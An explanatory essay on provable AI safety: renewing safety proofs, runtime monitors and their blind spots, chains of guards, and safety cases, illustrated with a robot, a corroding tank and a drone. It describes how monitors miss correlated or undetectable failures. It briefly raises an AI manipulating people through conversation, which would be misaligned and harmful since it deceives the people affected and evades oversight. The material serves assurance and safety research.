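Renewal is especially useful when the system changes its own surroundings. Dalrymple and colleagues give the example of drivers who become more aggressive around autonomous vehicles after getting used to them, and they expect powerful AI to create unprecedented situations. These effects can be seen only in data collected after deployment, starting with the first approved period.

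Frequent renewals are practical only if new proofs take little effort. Ammann plans a database that doesn't have to recheck everything when someone adds a fact. Every theorem in it would be true, barring errors in the proof checker or its axioms. But the theorem "if the model is right, the robot is safe" stays true even after observations refute the model. The database would therefore have to record which models have failed and withdraw the approvals that depend on them.

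### When the new proof repeats the old error

Suppose the owner of the steel tank needs a new safety proof every year. The model assumes the wall loses at most 0.1 mm a year to corrosion, but it actually loses 0.5 mm. The pressure readings always fit the model, so the proof succeeds every time. After eleven years, the model implies that the wall is at least 8.9 mm thick, and the owner gets approval for a twelfth year. The wall is actually 4.5 mm thick, and the tank bursts at the end of that year. All twelve proofs were mathematically correct, but the last eleven gave no protection beyond the first.

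Measuring the wall at the first renewal would have revealed the error, because the wall would have been 9.5 mm thick and the model predicted at least 9.9 mm. Safety would then depend on how the engineers corrected the model. If they blamed the extra corrosion on one bad year, they might enter the measured thickness each year but keep the old corrosion rate. The proof would still succeed at 4.5 mm, because the model would predict at least 4.4 mm a year later, and the tank would burst just as before. If they also corrected the rate after the first year, the new proof would show that the tank had eleven years left.

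Engineers often have little data about the changed environment when they repair a model. Suppose the robot's monitor has detected the headwind, and 55% of 150 new trial moves succeed. The one-sided form of Hoeffding's inequality then gives 95% confidence only that the success probability is above 0.45. With that figure, the new proof shows that the chance of falling is at most 77%, although the true chance is 23%. Even with about 3,700 trial moves, the bound would be 33%. Given either bound, the owner would be right not to send the robot out again from cell 6. The robot would need a different starting point or policy to return to work safely.

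The monitor also has to start again with each revised model, because a model fitted to past observations will agree with them and only later observations can test it. If every revised model gets its own false-alarm level of 5%, the total chance of a false alarm grows with each revision. Starting at 2.5% and halving the level each time keeps the total below 5%. But by the fourth model, the monitor's wealth must reach 320 instead of 20, and an error as large as the headwind takes about 272 steps to detect instead of 141.

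Repeated reviews help less if they all miss the same errors. Suppose each review finds half of the remaining errors that it can detect. If it can detect all of them, five reviews leave about 3% of the original errors. If this kind of review can't detect a fifth of the errors, five reviews leave more than 22%, and further reviews can't reduce that below 20%. Reviews are likely to miss the same errors when the same experts, data or AI model produce every version. To find the remaining errors, engineers have to change the review, for example by asking a separate team to build a second model or by measuring something the first model left out.

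## Whether monitoring removes the condition or moves it

Monitors and fallbacks, like the proofs they supplement, work only under certain conditions. Critics of provable AI safety conclude that the guarantee is still conditional. Defenders reply that the new conditions are easier to justify than the old one.

### The sceptical argument

Zac Hatfield-Dodds, who maintained a popular software testing tool, argues in the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated* that proving an AI system safe relative to a world model doesn't solve the problem, because "you've just moved it around a bit". Somebody still has to show that the model matches reality closely enough. Hatfield-Dodds would rather have researchers ask directly what could go wrong and why. Andrew Dickson similarly argues in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* that proofs can only be about simplified and uncertain representations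 of the world. Ammann quotes Dickson's essay in *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*.

The objection applies to monitors too. Any guarantee that a monitor will detect a wrong model must specify how the model can be wrong. A betting monitor will probably detect a headwind that is strong enough and lasts long enough, but not a single bad step or corrosion that no sensor measures. Anyone who relies on the monitor therefore assumes that the model fails only in detectable ways. *Towards Identifying and closing Gaps in Assurance of autonomous Road vehicleS* (2020) describes the same shift in safety assurance, calling monitors a form of run-time certification that moves the challenge from design to operation.

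A second monitor could check the assumptions of the first, for example by comparing the robot's wheel sensor with a camera. But the second monitor then depends on the camera working, and checking that takes a third monitor. Some engineers already build the second layer. *A Subjective Logic-based method for runtime confidence updates in safety arguments* (2026) describes work by Hawkins and Ryan Conmy in which monitors track safety indicators and further monitors, called meta-SPIs, challenge those indicators.

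### The defenders' reply

Dalrymple and colleagues answer that the objection is "fully general". They argue that every strategy for making AI safe depends on beliefs about the real world that could be wrong, and that a world model makes these beliefs explicit. This is a fair reply to anyone who prefers testing. A company that tests a system for a year and then releases it assumes that the future will resemble that year, often without writing this down. But the fact that other methods have the same weakness doesn't show that any particular model is accurate. A formal model can also easily leave some assumptions unstated, such as how accurate the sensors are.

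Dalrymple and colleagues also argue that an AI could be a serious danger only if it could carry out complicated plans reliably, in which case sufficiently accurate world models must be possible. This is less convincing, because a plan requires predictions only about the things it depends on, whereas a safety proof has to cover every way the plan could do harm. For example, a lorry driver can reliably plan a route without being able to predict who will step into the road.

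Ammann mainly argues that a model can be true without being exact, as when it gives a band of success probabilities for the robot. A monitor can also help where a model's accuracy is unproven. Ammann gives the example of Google DeepMind's table-tennis robot, which learned in a simulation that represents the soft rubber of the bat with three extra springs. Nobody has proved how accurate the springs are, but a monitor could detect when the real ball behaves differently from the simulated one. In a reply to Dickson, Martinez Suñe adds that the approach doesn't depend on guaranteeing a failure rate of zero.

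In a comment on Ammann's post, Hatfield-Dodds calls runtime monitoring an excellent idea, but "entirely pointless if you believed that we had a guarantee". That is true if the guarantee is unconditional, but a monitor is useful for a conditional guarantee because it can detect when the condition fails. Another commenter, who works on guaranteed safe AI, sees moving the problem as an advantage, because proofs about the other parts confine any remaining error to the world model and the specification.

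### The assumptions before and after

Whether the exchange is worthwhile depends on the assumptions, which the table compares for the robot on its line of cells. The first row lists what the proof assumes without a monitor, and the other rows list what the monitor and the fallback need.

| Assumption | Does the model already imply it? | How engineers could check it | What could break it along with the model |
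|---|---|---|---|
| Dynamics: every forward move succeeds with probability 0.65 to 0.85 | – | Many trial moves on every kind of floor | – |
| True sensors: the recorded cell is the actual cell | No, the model describes movement, not measurement | Compare with a different kind of sensor | Oil that makes the wheels spin, so a wheel counter records moves that didn't happen |
| Smallest violation: any wind outside the band is strong and lasts | Yes, a correct model has no violations | Only indirectly, for example from weather records | Short gusts |
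| Fastest harm: the robot slips back at most one cell per step | Yes, the model allows no longer slips | Calculate it from the robot's weight and the strongest wind, then test it | A storm that carries the robot several cells |
| Working fallback: the brakes hold, even at cell 1 | No, the model covers only forward moves | Test the brakes on the worst floors available | Ice, which causes slips and weakens the brakes |

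The assumptions about the smallest violation and the fastest harm are logically weaker than the original assumption that the model is right, because they hold whenever it is. Accurate sensors and a working fallback, such as brakes, are new requirements, although a robot that steered by its sensors would have needed accurate readings anyway. Together, the four assumptions are neither weaker nor stronger than the original, because the model can be right when the brakes are broken and wrong when they work.

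Engineers can sometimes shorten the list. For example, if the robot starts at least 13 cells from the drop, the size of the violation no longer matters.

The owner can also keep the original assumption. Suppose a needless attempt to stop does no harm. If the model is right, the original proof covers the robot for as long as it keeps moving, even if the monitor is useless. If the model is wrong but the other four assumptions hold, the three-part end-to-end bound applies. The robot loses its protection only if the model is wrong and at least one of the four assumptions fails. In this case, monitoring weakens the condition rather than removing it or merely moving it. This doesn't work for a car that might stop in the fast lane of a motorway, because a needless stop there is dangerous even if the model is right.

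How much the monitor helps the owner depends on whether its assumptions fail when the model is wrong. Suppose the model has a 5% chance of being wrong, and there is also a 5% chance that at least one of the monitor's four assumptions fails. If these events are independent, the chance of both is 0.25%. If the same ice causes both, the chance can be as high as 5%, no better than with the proof alone. Bloomfield and Rushby (2024), in *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective*, see no feasible way to validate independence and no strong reason to believe in it, since some situations are hard for every component. A cautious owner should therefore assume that the chance of both is the smaller of the two probabilities, not their product. The monitor then improves the guarantee only if its assumptions are more likely to hold than the model is to be right.

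### A clear gain and no gain

Bloomfield and Rushby describe an unmanned aircraft controlled by machine learning that is safe as long as it stays within a certain part of the airspace. A conventional navigation system checks its position, and a conventional guidance system takes over if the aircraft comes too close to the boundary. Suppose the aircraft's ground speed is at most 30 metres per second, its position error is at most 10 metres, and at most five seconds pass between the last acceptable reading and the end of the turn away from the boundary. A margin of 10 + 5 × 30 = 160 metres is then enough.

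With the guard, the owner no longer has to predict how a neural network will fly in every kind of weather. The owner instead needs a speed limit, a limit on position error and a working override, which engineers can test separately. A fault such as a loss of power could still disable both the main controller and the guard. But unexpected output from the neural network doesn't affect the navigation system, so replacing the prediction with these three conditions is a clear gain. The guard covers only the boundary, though, and doesn't prevent collisions inside it.

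Monitoring gains nothing when the monitor depends on the same assumption as the proof. In another of Bloomfield and Rushby's examples, a self-driving car's perception software can't detect white trucks against clouds. The software builds a model of the surroundings, uses it to predict the next sensor readings and compares the prediction with the actual readings. The model contains no truck, so the software predicts none and then detects none, and every check passes until the car hits the truck. The proof and the monitor both assume that the software detects every obstacle.

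Engineers can sometimes avoid a difficult assumption by changing the safety requirement. Hatfield-Dodds objects that proving the products of DNA synthesis machines harmless would first take something like a thousand years of progress in microbiology. Steve Omohundro, who co-wrote the proposal for safety proofs on these machines, replies under Ammann's post that the machine would only have to check each sequence against an approved list. Safety would then depend on the list and on nobody bypassing the check, instead of on a model of the human body. However, nobody could make a new sequence until someone had approved it.

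No such shortcut is known for an AI system that might manipulate people through conversation. One commenter on Ammann's post asks how anyone could build a sound model of human psychology. Another suggests assuming that people are safe from messages below a certain number of bits, but admits that nobody knows the right number. Like the aircraft's speed limit, this assumption limits how fast harm can happen, but engineers can't derive it from physics.

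### Where the regress can stop

The chain of monitors can end, because some of the questions about monitors are mathematical. Sokolsky and colleagues point out that a software library may change the format of the input before a component receives it, so an alarm might not correspond to a real violation. They therefore verify the monitor against the assumption before deployment. Whether the two match is a question about software, so a proof can settle it without another monitor.

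*The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* (Gumbau Mezquita, 2026) argues that the regress can't end when one general AI supervises another, because any supervisor able to audit a general AI would have to be a general AI too, and would be just as hard to verify. But an assumption monitor doesn't have to predict everything the supervised system might do. The robot's monitor multiplies a few numbers and compares the result with 20, and engineers can verify such a program completely. The argument would apply if the monitor or the fallback were a general AI that could rewrite its own code.

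Bloomfield and Rushby allow guards that use machine learning, provided that simpler systems guard them in turn and engineers can assure the last guard by conventional methods. They compare this to a nuclear power station, where a limitation system intervenes if the normal controls fail, and a shutdown system intervenes if the limitation system also fails. The safety claim depends on the shutdown system, while the other two make shutdowns rare. For the aircraft, the chain could end with someone comparing the navigation system's readings with a surveyed point on the ground. The last assumption is still about the world, but the evidence for it doesn't come from another monitor.

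Bloomfield and Rushby warn that runtime checks and the responses to them add complexity and can introduce new hazards. Another monitor is worth adding only if it removes more risk than it creates.

### Three meanings of "unconditional"

Part of the dispute is about what an unconditional guarantee would be.

Removing the condition could mean giving a guarantee that no longer depends on the original world model. Engineers can do this for some hazards. The aircraft's margin works no matter how the neural network flies, and the 13-cell margin works no matter how the wind affects the robot's chance of slipping. Both margins still depend on facts about sensors, speeds and brakes.

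No guarantee against physical harm can be free of assumptions about the world. For any machine, we can describe a world in which its sensors show nothing wrong, its brakes fail and somebody gets hurt. Only evidence can count against that possibility. Proofs about a program's output need fewer assumptions, but they still assume that the hardware runs the program correctly. Dickson gives the example of the Mars lander that carried the Perseverance rover. Engineers verified that its onboard software was free of certain bugs, but they didn't prove that the landing would succeed or that a short circuit wouldn't stop the computer.

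Finally, a guarantee could include the uncertainty about its own assumptions, as Dalrymple and colleagues do when they multiply by the chance that the model is right at each step. Suppose the delivery vehicle's chance of harm is at most 0.69% if all the assumptions hold, and its engineers are 95% confident that they do. Counting every failed assumption as harm, the total is at most

0.95 × 0.69% + 5% ≈ 5.7%.

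Most of this figure comes from doubt about the assumptions. With 99.9% confidence in them, the total would be about 0.8%. Such a bound is attainable, but the confidence is a subjective probability that someone has to justify.

Operating experience can help with that. According to Bloomfield and Rushby, if a system runs for n hours without failing and we know nothing else about it, it has only about an even chance of running another n hours without failing. If conventional assurance already gives strong reason to think the system has no faults, the same record supports about 10n further hours. They doubt that this reasoning applies to machine-learning components, because nobody understands them well enough. It may apply to a simple guard, which is a good reason to move the condition there.

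### How safety cases record what remains

A *safety case* is a document that organizes the reasons for believing a system is safe. It contains claims about the system and its environment, evidence for those claims, and the argument that connects the two. Conditions that the proof can't establish belong in the safety case as explicit claims.

Some of these claims can be checked only during operation. *Towards Continuous Assurance with Formal Verification and Assurance Cases* (2025) puts placeholders for them in the argument and gives each monitor an identifier that links its logs to the claim they support. An alarm then shows which part of the argument is in doubt.

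*Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* (2026) lists what engineers should specify for every monitored condition. For the aircraft, the entry could read as follows:

- **Assumption:** the aircraft is at least 160 metres inside the boundary.
- **Signal:** the position from the navigation system, once per second.
- **Decision rule:** any reading closer to the boundary than that, or no reading.
- **Response and deadline:** turn back, with the turn complete within four seconds.
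- **Authority:** the pilot on the ground decides whether the flight continues.

Engineers should also specify what happens when the monitor itself fails, for example because its data are out of date or operators receive too many alerts.

Other assumptions, such as the corrosion rate of the tank with only a pressure gauge, have no monitor. *Defeater Cards* (2026) offers a template for recording whatever might undermine a safety argument, along with the underlying assumptions, the event that would reveal the problem, the reviewer and the remaining risk. The tank's card could name the corrosion limit, the laboratory tests behind it and the date of the next wall measurement. But a card can only cover a problem someone has thought of, and Bloomfield and Rushby consider identifying assumptions about the environment one of the most error-prone parts of engineering.

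A safety case also needs probabilities, but *CUBICS* (2026) notes that monitors typically report only whether a constraint has been violated. Engineers can use operating records to update their confidence in a claim, but a year without alarms is evidence only against the violations the monitor could have detected.

The safety case, simulations and monitor also have to use the same operating limits. Zou (2026), in *What Today's "World Models" Can and Cannot Tell Us About Safety*, warns that each may define them differently. Suppose the robot's safety case puts the probability that a forward move succeeds at 0.65 or higher, but a programmer has set the monitor's limit to 0.60 to avoid needless stops. In a steady wind that lowers the probability to 0.62, the robot falls in about 5% of trips, twice the proved bound, and the monitor has at most a 5% chance of ever raising an alarm. Having the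 proof and the monitor both read the limit from the same entry in the safety case would prevent this mismatch.
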